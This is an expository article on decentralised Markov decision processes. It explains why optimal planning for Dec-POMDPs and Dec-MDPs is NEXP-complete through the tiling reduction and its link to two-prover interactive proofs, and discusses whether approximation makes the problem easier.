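# Optimally solving decentralised Markov decision processes: which problem classes are tractable and which are not

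## What is a decentralised Markov decision process, and what does solving one optimally mean?

A decentralised Markov decision process is a mathematical model of a team that jointly controls an uncertain system, with each member acting on its own observations. The members share a single goal and all affect how well the team does, but none of them observes the whole system while it runs. Examples include two robots pushing a box, spacecraft on a joint mission and stations sharing a radio channel. Communication in such teams takes time, uses bandwidth or is impossible, so each member has to choose most of its actions without hearing from the others.

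Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2009, reposted 2014), in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, trace the model back to work by Witsenhausen in 1971. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000, reposted 2013) gave it its present form in artificial intelligence in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, where they asked how much computation it takes to find the best plan for such a team. Provably, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this in general. Some restricted versions are far easier, and telling them apart from the hard ones requires exact definitions, starting with the case of one agent.

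### One agent

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a single agent acting in a system that responds with some randomness. It has a finite set S of states, including a start state s₀, and a finite set A of actions. A table P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that transition. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The process runs for a horizon of T steps, and the agent aims to maximise the expected sum of its rewards.

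The agent in an MDP always observes the state, so a policy can be a simple table with one action for each state and each time. Finding the best table is a matter of working backwards from the end. Let Vₜ(s) be the most the agent can expect to collect from time t on, starting in s, with nothing left to collect once the horizon is reached. Then

Vₜ(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + Vₜ₊₁(s′)], summed over s′.

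Each entry needs only the entries for the following time step, and the whole computation takes about T·|S|²·|A| operations.

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent no longer sees the state. After each action it receives an observation from a finite set Ω, with a probability that depends on the action and on the states before and after it. Many states may be compatible with the same observation, so earlier observations matter, and a policy has to map histories of observations to actions. The standard way to summarise a history is with a belief state, which assigns a probability to each state of the system. The agent updates it by Bayes' rule after every action and observation. Astrom showed in 1965 that the belief state is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it retains everything from the history that the agent needs to act optimally. A POMDP is therefore equivalent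 to an MDP whose states are beliefs. This MDP is awkward because it has a continuum of states, but it still has a single decision-maker who always knows the current belief state.

### Several agents

When two or more agents each receive their own observations, the model becomes a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. A standard example is "Meeting under Uncertainty", in which two robots on a grid have to meet as soon as possible and cannot observe each other. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004, reposted 2011) uses this example throughout its analysis. Robot i reaches the cell it aimed for with probability Pᵢ, and otherwise stays where it was (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2005, *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents*).

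In 2002 Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in a longer paper also called *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, defined the two-agent Dec-POMDP as a tuple with these components:

| Component | Meaning | In the meeting problem |
|---|---|---|
| S, with start s₀ | the states of the system | the positions of both robots |
| A₁, A₂ | the actions of each agent | north, south, east, west, stay |
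| P(s′ \| s, a₁, a₂) | transition probabilities, given both actions | each move succeeds or leaves the robot in place |
| R(s, a₁, a₂, s′) | one reward for the whole team | a small penalty for every step before they meet |
| Ω₁, Ω₂ | the observations each agent may receive | a robot's own coordinates |
| O(o₁, o₂ \| s, a₁, a₂, s′) | probability of each pair of observations | each robot reads its own position correctly |
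| T | the horizon | the number of moves allowed |

More agents simply mean more action sets and observation sets. With one agent the definition collapses back to the POMDP.

Two features of the tuple distinguish the Dec-POMDP from related models. The agents share one reward function, so they have no conflict of interest; if each had its own, the model would be a partially observable stochastic game. Each agent also receives its own observations. If all agents always had the same information, one could treat them as a single agent whose actions have several parts, and single-agent methods would apply unchanged.

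### Policies and their value

An agent's history is the sequence of observations it has received so far. A local policy δᵢ assigns an action to every history agent i might have, including the empty history before the first move. A joint policy δ consists of one local policy for each agent. For the robots, a local policy determines which way to move from the list of cells that robot has occupied, and it cannot depend on the other robot's list.

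To put a value on a joint policy, Bernstein and colleagues first define the probability that the agents accumulate particular histories while the system ends up in a particular state. Write this as Pδ(h₁, h₂, q), where h₁ and h₂ are histories of equal length and q is a state. It equals 1 for two empty histories and the start state, and it grows one step at a time:

Pδ(h₁o₁, h₂o₂, s′) = Σ Pδ(h₁, h₂, q) · P(s′ | q, δ₁(h₁), δ₂(h₂)) · O(o₁, o₂ | q, δ₁(h₁), δ₂(h₂), s′), summed over q.

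The value of δ is then the expected total reward:

V(δ) = Σ Pδ(h₁, h₂, q) · P(s′ | q, δ₁(h₁), δ₂(h₂)) · R(q, δ₁(h₁), δ₂(h₂), s′),

where the sum covers every pair of histories of equal length up to T − 1 and all states q and s′. Solving the Dec-POMDP optimally means finding a joint policy for which no other has a higher V. A pair of policies that neither agent can improve alone does not qualify if some different pair does better.

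### When the observations add up to the state

In the plain meeting problem, each robot knows its own position, and the two positions are the whole state. This property is called joint full observability, which means that some function J maps any pair of observations that can occur to the state, J(o₁, o₂) = s′. A Dec-POMDP with this property is a Dec-MDP. If the state also included rough terrain on the grid that neither robot could sense, the problem would still be a Dec-POMDP but not a Dec-MDP.

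A Dec-MDP is harder to solve than an MDP because no agent ever has both arguments of J. A strip of four cells gives a numerical example of the resulting loss. Robot 1 starts in cell 1 and robot 2 in cell 4. They have two steps, each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8, and the team earns a reward of 1 if the robots share a cell at the end. Both should clearly move inwards first. That leaves them in cells 2 and 3 with probability 0.64, in cells 2 and 4 with probability 0.16, and in cells 1 and 3 with probability 0.16. With probability 0.04 neither has moved, and they can no longer meet in time.

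If the robots are in neighbouring cells, a single controller that observes both positions holds one still and sends the other to it, which works with probability 0.8. If there is an empty cell between them, the controller sends both into it, which works with probability 0.64. Its overall chance of success is 0.64 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.64 = 0.7168.

The robots cannot copy the controller's policy. When robot 1 reaches cell 2, it observes only its own position. Its partner may be in the adjacent cell or still in cell 4, and the controller would act differently in the two cases. An optimal joint policy fixes the robots' roles beforehand, so that robot 1 goes to cell 2 and waits while robot 2 keeps heading for cell 2 whatever happens. If robot 2's first move fails, the attempt fails, although the controller could often have saved it. The value of this joint policy is 0.64 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.64 = 0.6144.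 The mirror-image policy does equally well and no other joint policy does better, so acting on separate observations lowers the best achievable value by about 0.10.

The strip also shows why planning is centralised. If the robots chose their policies separately and each picked the waiting role, robot 1 would stop in cell 2, robot 2 would stop in cell 3, and they would never meet. A planner with the full model therefore has to choose the two local policies as a pair before the robots set off. The 2000 paper calls this "centralized planning for distributed agents". It is usually possible because, as Goldman and Zilberstein point out, the obstacles to sharing information in a cooperative team arise mostly during execution. The problem is still decentralised, because each robot must be able to follow its policy using only its own history.

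A robot in a team generally cannot condense its history into a belief over system states, as a single agent in a POMDP can. Suppose robot 1 is in cell 2 and assigns probability 0.8 to its partner being in cell 3. That probability depends on robot 2's policy and would change if that policy changed. In a longer problem, a distribution over system states is also not enough to predict robot 2's next action, which depends on a history that robot 1 has not seen. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues identify the lack of a common estimate as a main reason why Dec-POMDPs are so much harder than POMDPs.

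### The yes-or-no version, and a convention about the horizon

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions, so we restate the optimisation problem as whether, given a Dec-POMDP, a horizon T and a number K, some joint policy has value at least K. For the four-cell strip, the answer is yes at K = 0.6 and no at K = 0.7, but for the controller that observes both robots it is yes at both. Finding an optimal joint policy is at least as hard as answering this question, because we could compare the optimal policy's value with K. Hardness results for the question therefore also apply to finding an optimal policy.

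Bernstein and colleagues also require in their definition that the horizon be smaller than the number of states, T < |S|, an assumption they call unusual. Lower bounds proved under this assumption still hold without it, because the unrestricted problem includes the short-horizon problem and is therefore at least as hard. The upper bounds need the assumption because it keeps histories short relative to the size of the input.

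The short-horizon convention matters even with one agent. A horizon of a million steps takes only twenty binary digits to write down, so the number of steps can be exponential in the length of the input. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) proved that finding an optimal policy for an ordinary MDP is complete for exponential time when the horizon is written in binary, which settled a question open since 1987. The same problem is solvable in polynomial time under the short-horizon convention, so a complexity result in this field means little unless one knows which convention it uses.

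### The complexity classes

A complexity class collects problems by the resources needed to solve them, measured against the size n of the input. Five classes matter for these models:

- P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, such as n² or n³ steps.
- NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Equivalently, a machine that could guess the right certificate would solve them in polynomial time.
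- PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.
- EXP allows exponential time, meaning 2 raised to some fixed power of n.
- NEXP is to EXP what NP is to P. The machine may guess and then has exponential time to check, so the certificate itself can be exponentially long.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow illustrates NP in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) with the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is quick, since it means looking up 44,850 pairs. Nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every possible group.

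Each class in the list contains the ones before it. Theorists have proved that P differs from EXP, and hence from NEXP. Whether P differs from NP was still open when Fortnow wrote on 3 December 2026, and so is whether EXP differs from NEXP. An argument called padding links the two questions. If we lengthen the inputs of any NEXP problem with exponentially many blank symbols, the guessing machine runs in time polynomial in the new length, so the padded problem is in NP. If P equalled NP, an ordinary computer could also solve the padded problem in time polynomial in the new length. That time is exponential in the original length, so EXP would equal NEXP. A proof that EXP and NEXP differ would therefore also prove that P and NP differ.

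Reductions let us compare individual problems. Problem A reduces to problem B if an efficient procedure converts every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so a fast method for B gives a fast method for A. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. Complete problems are therefore the hardest in the class. It is proved that NEXP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, while the same belief about NP- and PSPACE-complete problems rests on unproved conjectures.

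Guessing machines do not exist, so their running time is not the time a real computer needs to solve these problems. The obvious way to simulate one is to try every sequence of guesses, which takes time exponential in the machine's running time, and so doubly exponential time for NEXP. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how slow any algorithm for logical satisfiability must be. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes a by-product, a general simulation of guessing machines that is faster than the obvious one. For a machine that runs for t steps, it divides the exponent by roughly the square root of log t. This is an advance in theory, but the bound for a NEXP-complete planning problem remains doubly exponential.

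### Two benchmarks and a count

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) gives the single-agent results against which decentralised models can be compared. With a short horizon, the threshold question for MDPs is P-complete. The backward computation above solves it in polynomial time, but there is probably no highly parallel algorithm for it. For POMDPs the question is PSPACE-complete, so when the state is hidden, even the single-agent problem has no polynomial-time exact algorithm unless P = PSPACE. For general Dec-POMDPs it is NEXP-complete.

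A local policy can be drawn as a tree. The root holds the first action, and each possible observation leads down a branch to a node that holds the next action. With two possible observations, a tree for T = 3 has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 nodes. If there are also two possible actions at every node, the agent has 2⁷ = 128 different policies, and two such agents have 16,384 joint policies, few enough to try them all. At T = 5 the tree has 31 nodes, so each agent has 2³¹ policies, about two billion, and the pair has 2⁶² joint policies. A computer that evaluated a billion joint policies every second would need about 146 years to try them all. At T = 6 there are 2¹²⁶ joint policies.

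A large number of policies does not by itself make a problem hard. An MDP with 16 states, two actions and a horizon of 5 has 2⁸⁰ policies, far more than the two agents have at T = 5, yet the backward computation finds the best one in a few thousand operations. This works because the best action in a state at a given time does not depend on how the agent got there, so each entry of the table needs to be computed only once. A Dec-POMDP cannot in general be solved this way, because the best action after one agent's history depends on what the other agent would do after each of its own possible histories, and those choices depend in turn on the first agent's policy.

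## Why is the general problem NEXP-complete, even for two agents?

The first lower bounds for decentralised planning came from problems in which each agent decides only once. *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1982) considered two distant agents that each make one observation and then choose one action without communicating. A table lists the acceptable pairs of actions for every pair of observations, and the problem is to determine whether two decision rules exist that always comply with the table. The problem can be solved in linear time if both agents have two actions, but it is NP-complete if one of them has a third. *Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems* (Tsitsiklis and Athans, 1985) proved that it is also NP-complete for three agents with two actions each.

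Each step of a decentralised Markov process contains a team decision of this kind. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1986) therefore remarked in *Intractable Problems in Control Theory* that "NP-completeness (or worse) follows" for such processes.

There was good reason to suspect that the problem is harder over many steps than over one. The input to the one-step problem lists every possible observation, so a pair of decision rules is no longer than the input and can serve as a short certificate. Over T steps, an agent can have exponentially many histories, and a joint policy has to prescribe an action for each of them. A certificate of that length suggests NEXP rather than NP, but it doesn't prove that the problem is NEXP-hard, as the example of ordinary MDPs shows.

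In 2000, Bernstein and colleagues proved that the threshold problem is NEXP-complete for Dec-POMDPs with two or more agents and for Dec-MDPs with three or more. For Dec-MDPs with two agents, they knew only that the problem is PSPACE-hard and belongs to NEXP, and they thought planning might be easier for two agents than for three when the team collectively observes the state. Their longer 2002 paper settled this case by proving that the threshold problem is NEXP-complete for both Dec-POMDPs and Dec-MDPs with any fixed number of agents from two upwards, under the short-horizon convention T < |S|.

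### Membership: guess a joint policy and evaluate it

To prove that the problem is in NEXP, we need a guessing machine that solves it in exponential time. The machine first guesses a joint policy. An agent with |Ωᵢ| ≥ 2 possible observations needs actions for fewer than |Ωᵢ|ᵀ histories, and because T < |S|, this number is at most exponential in the input size. The machine can therefore write down an action for every history of every agent in exponential time.

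The machine then checks that the policy has value at least K. Because it has both local policies, it can treat the team as a single agent whose observations are pairs (o₁, o₂) and whose actions are pairs (a₁, a₂). For each sequence of observation pairs, it computes the belief state, looks up the actions that the two local policies prescribe, and calculates the expected reward. It then weights each reward by the probability of its sequence and sums the results. There are at most exponentially many sequences, so the calculation takes exponential time.

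The machine answers "yes" if the guessed joint policy's total reaches K, so some guess leads to a "yes" exactly when such a policy exists.

### The tiling problem

For the lower bound, Bernstein and colleagues start from TILING, which earlier work had shown to be NEXP-complete. An instance consists of an n × n board, a list L of tile types (tile-0, tile-1 and so on), and two relations, H and V. H contains the pairs of types that may lie side by side, in left-to-right order, and V contains the pairs that may be vertical neighbours. A tiling assigns a type to every square. It is consistent if square (0, 0) has tile-0 and all neighbouring squares satisfy H and V. The problem is to decide whether a consistent tiling exists.

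The difficulty comes from writing n in binary. A side of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576 squares, takes 21 binary digits to write down, but the board has about 10¹² squares. A tiling is therefore exponentially longer than the input, and it can encode the run of a guessing machine. Each row of tiles represents the contents of the machine's memory at one moment, and the two relations allow one row to follow another only if the machine could have made that step. An exponentially large board can hold an exponentially long run, so TILING is as hard as any problem in NEXP.

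A reduction must convert each instance of TILING into a team problem in polynomial time. The instance consists of only about log n digits plus the tile types and relations, so the team problem cannot have a state for every square.

### A quiz about two squares

The solution is to test the agents on two squares instead of having them lay the whole board. The process draws the squares at random and gives the address of one to agent 1 and the address of the other to agent 2. Each agent then chooses a tile for its square, and the team loses a point if the two tiles could not belong to one consistent tiling. Each agent's policy must specify a tile for every possible address, so it amounts to a complete tiling even though the process testing it is small.

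In the 2000 version, the process reveals the addresses one bit at a time over 4 log n steps (logarithms here are to base 2, and n is a power of two). While the bits come out, a handful of small automata work out how the two squares are related. The state contains only the latest bit, a count of the bits so far, and what the automata have found. At the end each agent chooses a tile, and the team receives 0 if all of these conditions hold and −1 otherwise:

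- if the squares are the same, so are the tiles;
- if agent 1's square is (0, 0), its tile is tile-0;
- if agent 1's square is immediately to the left of agent 2's, the tiles are a pair in H;
- if agent 1's square is immediately above agent 2's, the tiles are a pair in V.

Rewards are never positive and every pair of squares can come up, so a joint policy has value 0 only if it passes the test for every pair. The condition on identical squares forces both agents to use the same tiling, and the other conditions force that tiling to be consistent. Conversely, if a consistent tiling exists, the agents can both adopt it in advance and always receive reward 0. With the threshold K = 0, the planning problem and the TILING instance therefore have the same answer.

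A small example shows why the agents' separate information is essential here. Take n = 4 and two tile types, let H contain only the pair (tile-0, tile-1), and let V require vertical neighbours to match. No consistent tiling exists, because the second square in a row would have to be tile-1 as the right-hand neighbour of the first and tile-0 as the left-hand neighbour of the third. A single controller that saw both addresses could still score 0 every time by answering tile-0 for the left square and tile-1 for the right when asked about any two horizontal neighbours, and tile-0 twice in all other cases.

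Two separate agents cannot adapt their answers like this. At least one test must fail in each of the four rows, and each pair of squares comes up with probability 1/256. No joint policy can therefore have a value above −4/256 = −1/64. Filling the columns with tile-0, tile-1, tile-0, tile-1 achieves this bound.

### Removing the hidden state

This process is a Dec-POMDP but not a Dec-MDP, because neither agent observes how the two squares are related. In 2000, Bernstein and colleagues turned it into a Dec-MDP by adding a third agent that observes the entire state but has only one action. The team's observations then determine the state, and the third agent cannot help the other two choose tiles. In a Dec-MDP with only two agents, each part of the state must be visible to at least one of the agents choosing tiles.

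That would ruin the quiz if the state included the relation between the squares too early. On the impossible board above, an agent that knew it had the left-hand square of a neighbouring pair would answer tile-0, and one that knew it had the right-hand square would answer tile-1. The 2002 construction therefore computes the relation only after both agents have committed to their tiles.

By then the process no longer has the addresses, because storing them would require a separate state for each of the n⁴ possible pairs. For a board of side 2²⁰, that is 2⁸⁰ pairs. The agents therefore have to repeat their addresses, and the process needs a way to deter them from lying. Storing one bit of each agent's address is enough if the agent does not know which bit was stored, because any bit it falsifies might be the one the process checks.

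The stored bit must also be visible to one of the agents, or the problem would again fail to be a Dec-MDP. Showing an agent its own checked bit would let it lie safely about all the others. Each agent therefore sees the bit that the process has kept from its partner's address. The complete process has five phases:

- Select, one step: for each agent, the process draws one of the 2 log n positions in its address and a value, 0 or 1, for the bit in that position. It stores these throughout the run.
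- Generate, 2 log n + 1 steps: the process reveals a random address to each agent, bit by bit, using the stored value when it reaches the stored position. It forgets every other bit after one step. The agents still have the full addresses because their policies can depend on their whole histories.
- Query, one step: each agent chooses a tile for its square, and the state records both choices.
- Echo, 2 log n steps: the agents repeat their addresses bit by bit. A wrong value in a stored position costs a point. An automaton reads the echoed bits and determines whether the squares are equal, neighbours or neither.
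- Test, one step: the team loses a point if the recorded tiles violate the condition that applies to the two echoed addresses.

The components of the state divide between the agents as follows:

| Component of the state | Agent that observes it |
|---|---|
| phase and step within the phase | both |
| relation between the addresses echoed so far, and whether both may still be (0, 0) | both |
| position and value of the bit stored from agent 2's address | agent 1 |
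| agent 1's latest address bit and its chosen tile | agent 1 |
| position and value of the bit stored from agent 1's address | agent 2 |
| agent 2's latest address bit and its chosen tile | agent 2 |

Every component appears in the right-hand column, so the two observations together always determine the state.

The state set also stays small. Most components take only a few values, or a number of values proportional to log n or to the number of tile types. The automaton in the echo phase needs on the order of (log n)² states, because it can recognise that agent 2's square is one step to the right of agent 1's without storing either square's coordinates. Adding 1 to a binary number turns any run of 1s at the low end into 0s and the next 0 into 1, and leaves the remaining digits unchanged. The automaton checks the column digits for this pattern, then checks that all the row digits agree.

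### A run on a board with sixteen squares

Bernstein and colleagues illustrate the construction with a board of side n = 4. An address has four bits, numbered 0 to 3. Bits 0 and 1 give the column and bits 2 and 3 give the row, lowest digit first in both cases. One run goes like this:

| Steps | Phase | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | select | learns that bit 1 of its partner's address will be 1 | learns that bit 2 of its partner's address will be 1 |
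| 2–6 | generate | receives 1, 0, 1, 0, which is square (1, 1) | receives 0, 1, 1, 0, which is square (2, 1) |
| 7 | query | chooses tile-0 | chooses tile-1 |
| 8–11 | echo | repeats 1, 0, 1, 0 | repeats 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| 12 | test | waits | waits |

During the echo, the process checks bit 2 of agent 1's address and bit 1 of agent 2's, and both are correct. The automaton reads the bit pairs (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The column goes up by one and the row stays the same, so the squares are horizontal neighbours. In this instance tile-1 is allowed to the right of tile-0, and the team's total reward is 0.

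The horizon is T = 4 log n + 4, which gives 12 steps for a board of side n = 4. A board of side 2²⁰ has about 10¹² squares, but the quiz takes only 84 steps. Doubling the side quadruples the number of squares and adds four steps.

### Why only a consistent tiling avoids every penalty

If a consistent tiling exists, the agents agree on it beforehand, use it to answer the query, and echo their addresses truthfully. They never lose a point, so the value is 0. This part of the argument doesn't require finding the tiling, because the planning problem is only to decide whether such a policy exists.

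The converse is harder to prove, because each agent now knows one bit of its partner's address and might exploit it. Since no reward is positive, a joint policy with value 0 must avoid penalties in every possible run. Bernstein and colleagues use three claims to derive a consistent tiling from any such policy.

The first claim is that the agents echo truthfully. Suppose agent 1 would misreport some bit after a history that can occur. Agent 1 has not seen which of its bits the process stored, so there is a possible run in which it observes exactly the same things and the process stored the misreported bit. In that run the agents lose a point for the misreport, so the policy's value is below 0.

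This argument has a potential gap, because agent 2 knows which of agent 1's bits the process stored. Both agents can observe the relation between the echoed addresses as it develops, so agent 2 might misreport some of its own bits to signal to agent 1. Induction rules this out. At the first echoed bit, no signal can have arrived yet, so both agents must tell the truth. If they have been truthful up to some later bit, agent 2's echoes have depended only on its own address and conveyed nothing about the stored bit. Agent 1 therefore still doesn't know which bit was stored and must be truthful again. Agent 2's choice of tile might also depend on the stored bit, but agent 1 never sees that tile.

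The second claim is that the agents' answers to certain queries define a single tiling. Agent 1 knows one bit of its partner's address and can compare it with the same bit of its own. If the bits differ, the squares differ, and agent 1 can be sure that nobody will compare its tile with another tile for the same square. If the bits agree, both agents may have the same square, and Bernstein and colleagues call the query dangerous for agent 1. In the run above, agent 1 knows that bit 1 of its partner's address is 1, and its own bit 1 is 0, so its query is not dangerous. Agent 2 knows that bit 2 of its partner's address is 1, and its own bit 2 is also 1, so its query is dangerous.

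For any square (x, y), every dangerous history in which agent 1 has that square is compatible with every dangerous history in which agent 2 has it, so each such pair occurs together in some run. In that run the agents echo truthfully, the automaton detects that the squares are equal, and the test requires equal tiles. Agent 1's answer in each of its dangerous histories for the square must therefore match agent 2's answer in each of its own, so all these answers are the same tile, whichever agent gives it and whichever bit of its partner's address that agent has seen. We call this tile f(x, y).

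We still have to prove the third claim, that the tiling f is consistent. The squares (x, y) and (x + 1, y) have the same row digits, so their addresses share at least one bit. In some runs the process gives these squares to agents 1 and 2 and stores a shared bit from both addresses. Both queries are then dangerous, so the agents answer f(x, y) and f(x + 1, y), and the test checks the pair against H. If the pair violated H, the agents would lose a point with positive probability. Vertical neighbours share their column digits, so the same argument applies to V. If both agents receive square (0, 0), the test makes sure that f(0, 0) is tile-0.

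A joint policy with value 0 therefore exists exactly when a consistent tiling exists, so two-agent Dec-MDPs are NEXP-hard. Adding agents that each have only one action extends the result to larger teams. If the board's side length is not a power of two, the construction uses the next power of two and a larger automaton that skips the tile test when an address falls outside the board.

The hard instances have few of the complications of real teamwork. Only the two addresses and the stored bits are random, every observation is exact, all rewards are 0 or −1, and neither agent can influence the other's address. In *Complexity of Decentralized Control*, Allen and Zilberstein later modified the reduction to cover teams whose members interact in more limited ways.

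### What is proved outright and what is conditional

P provably differs from NEXP, so the general problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, and this result doesn't depend on any conjecture. Babai, Fortnow and Lund note in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, citing earlier work, that NEXP also differs from NP. The general problem is therefore provably outside NP, which resolves the "or worse" of 1986. Being outside NP means that its "yes" answers do not all have short certificates that a computer can check quickly.

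P ≠ NEXP is proved unconditionally, but it rules out only deterministic polynomial-time algorithms for NEXP-complete problems. Babai and colleagues pointed out in 1991 that nobody had ruled out polynomial-time randomised algorithms with a small chance of error for every problem in NEXP. Few theorists would expect such algorithms to exist.

The problems need more than polynomial time, but claims about how much more are conditional. If EXP ≠ NEXP, solving them takes more than exponential time in the worst case. The 2000 paper suggested that they probably need doubly exponential time. That may be right, but it doesn't follow from EXP ≠ NEXP, because many growth rates lie between exponential and doubly exponential.

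Proving that EXP differs from NEXP would be at least as hard as proving that P differs from NP. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that settled an algebraic relative of P versus NP. They showed that VP differs from VNP, a result about how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that theorists have regarded this problem as a "warmup" for P versus NP since the late 1970s. The result does not decide P versus NP, and the super-exponential bound for decentralised planning remains conditional.

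One way to solve a Dec-MDP would be to translate it into an equivalent POMDP and use an existing solver. The theorem implies that if this translation could be done in polynomial time, every problem in NEXP would be solvable with polynomial memory, and PSPACE, EXP and NEXP would be the same class. Bernstein and colleagues call their result evidence against such a translation, but it was not a proof, because nobody had proved that these classes differ.

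### Two agents as two provers

Complexity theorists had found the same jump in difficulty a decade earlier, when they studied interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a verifier with polynomial time and access to random numbers checks a claim by questioning a prover with unlimited computing power. The prover answers so as to make the verifier accept, whether or not the claim is true. With one prover, the verifier can check exactly the problems in PSPACE. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that the verifier can check exactly the problems in NEXP when it questions two provers that cannot communicate with each other.

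The tiling quiz has the same structure as a two-prover interactive proof. The process corresponds to the verifier, the agents to the provers, the addresses to the questions, and a joint policy to the pair of strategies the provers agree on beforehand. Membership in NEXP is also proved the same way. For two-prover proofs, one guesses the provers' strategies and tries all the verifier's random choices.

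The comparison with provers also explains why a second agent matters so much. A single prover can adapt each answer to the earlier questions, like the single controller on the impossible board. The verifier can hold two separated provers to a fixed set of answers by asking the second prover one of the first prover's questions and comparing their answers. In the quiz, this check is the comparison of tiles for identical squares. POMDPs and Dec-POMDPs show the same contrast between PSPACE and NEXP.

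The result of Babai and colleagues is stronger in one respect, because their verifier accepts true claims with probability close to 1 and false ones with probability close to 0. In the tiling quiz of 2000, a single failing pair of squares on a board of side 2²⁰ lowers the value by only 2⁻⁸⁰, so the tiling reduction shows that exact planning is hard but does not show whether approximate planning is.

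The connection between teams and NEXP is even older. In *Multiple-person alternation*, Peterson and Reif (1979) analysed computation as a team game with incomplete information. According to Babai and colleagues, Peterson and Reif showed that NEXP corresponds to a three-player game in which two teammates who cannot communicate with each other play against the third.

Aaronson, Impagliazzo and Moshkovitz (2014), in *AM with Multiple Merlins*, describe two-prover proofs as cooperative games, which also helps explain the gap between the 1980s bound and the final theorem. A referee draws a pair of questions, sends one to each player, and scores the pair of answers. If the input lists all questions, answers and scores in tables, finding how well the players can do is an NP-level problem. If the input instead contains short procedures for drawing questions and scoring answers, the game can be exponentially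 larger than its description, and the difficulty rises to NEXP. The one-step team problem of 1982 comes with its full table of observations. A Dec-MDP comes with a table for only a single step, but running it for T steps generates exponentially many histories, and each history is in effect a separate question to an agent.

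## Do approximation, bounded memory or a different horizon remove the hardness?

The tiling proof depends on the difference between a perfect team and one that loses almost nothing, which few people with a real planning problem would care about. They might also prefer policies short enough to store, or have a task that lasts two steps or never ends. Allowing approximation, limiting policy size or changing the horizon gives a different mathematical problem, which may have a different complexity.

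### Accepting a small error

Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein (2003), in *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems*, showed that approximation does not lower some complexity bounds for coordination. As Seuken and Zilberstein state the result, finding an ε-optimal joint policy is NEXP-hard, even for Dec-MDPs. A joint policy δ is ε-optimal if V(δ) ≥ V(δ*) − ε, where δ* is an optimal joint policy. Here ε is an absolute amount of reward, not a percentage. The local policies may depend on whole histories.

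An absolute error means little without a scale for the rewards. If we multiply all rewards by 1,000, an error of 1 becomes as demanding as an error of 0.001 was before. Scaling the rewards gives a short proof that estimating the best achievable value to within any fixed absolute error ε is hard if rewards may be large. In the two-agent Dec-MDP that Bernstein and colleagues built in 2002, every possible run has a probability of at least 1/M, where M = 4n⁴(log n)². If no consistent tiling exists, every joint policy incurs a penalty in at least one run. Raising the penalty from 1 to 3εM therefore makes the best value at most −3ε in that case, while it remains 0 if a consistent tiling exists. An estimate with an error of at most ε distinguishes the two cases. For a board of side 2²⁰, M has only 91 binary digits, so the reward table stays short.

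Large penalties also make it hard to guarantee even a small fraction of the optimal value, such as 1%. Goldsmith and Mundhenk's *Competition adds complexity* uses a simplified quiz on a board of side 2ᵏ. The process gives the two agents either the same square or two neighbouring squares, and they cannot tell which. There are fewer than 2²ᵏ⁺² possible tests, all equally likely. The team earns 1 for passing its test and loses 2²ᵏ⁺² for failing. If a consistent tiling exists, the team can achieve an expected reward of 1. Otherwise, every joint policy fails at least one test, and the penalty for that failure outweighs the rewards from all the other tests, so the policy's value is negative.

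The impossible board with sixteen squares gives 40 tests, of which 16 use identical squares, 12 use horizontal neighbours and 12 use vertical neighbours. The team gains 1 for each test it passes and loses 64 for each it fails. At least one test fails in each of the four rows, so the best average value is (36 − 4 × 64)/40 = −5.5, compared with −1/64 in the original quiz. It is therefore NEXP-hard even to determine whether a team can achieve a positive expected reward.

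One objection is that these gaps come from enormous penalties. Bernstein and colleagues (2000) rule out such penalties by allowing only a constant number of bits for each entry in the reward table. With small rewards, there is a gap only if every flaw in a tiling shows up in a large share of the tests.

For easier problems, repeating a test is enough to produce a gap in value. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) constructs a problem with a single agent that observes nothing. The best value is 1 if a given logical formula is satisfiable and below 1 − ε if it is not. One way to produce such a gap is to pick a clause at random, have the agent assign truth values to the variables without knowing which clause it is, and repeat the test many times. If the formula has 100 clauses and is unsatisfiable, the agent fails each test with probability at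 least 1/100, so its chance of passing 69 in a row is below one half. The tiling quiz on a board of side 2²⁰ might need about 2⁸⁰ repetitions for the same effect, far more than the horizon allows.

Interactive proofs create a gap by encoding the solution. In the two-prover proofs of Babai, Fortnow and Lund, the encoding is a polynomial, and the provers answer questions about it. Two different polynomials of low degree disagree at almost every point, so an error in one place affects nearly the whole encoding. Rabinovich and colleagues therefore represent multi-agent systems as multi-prover protocols. Converting such a proof into a Dec-MDP still requires care, because a verifier may use polynomial memory, and a process with that much memory would need exponentially many states. The agents have to do most of the bookkeeping while a small process checks it, as in the echo phase of the tiling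 proof.

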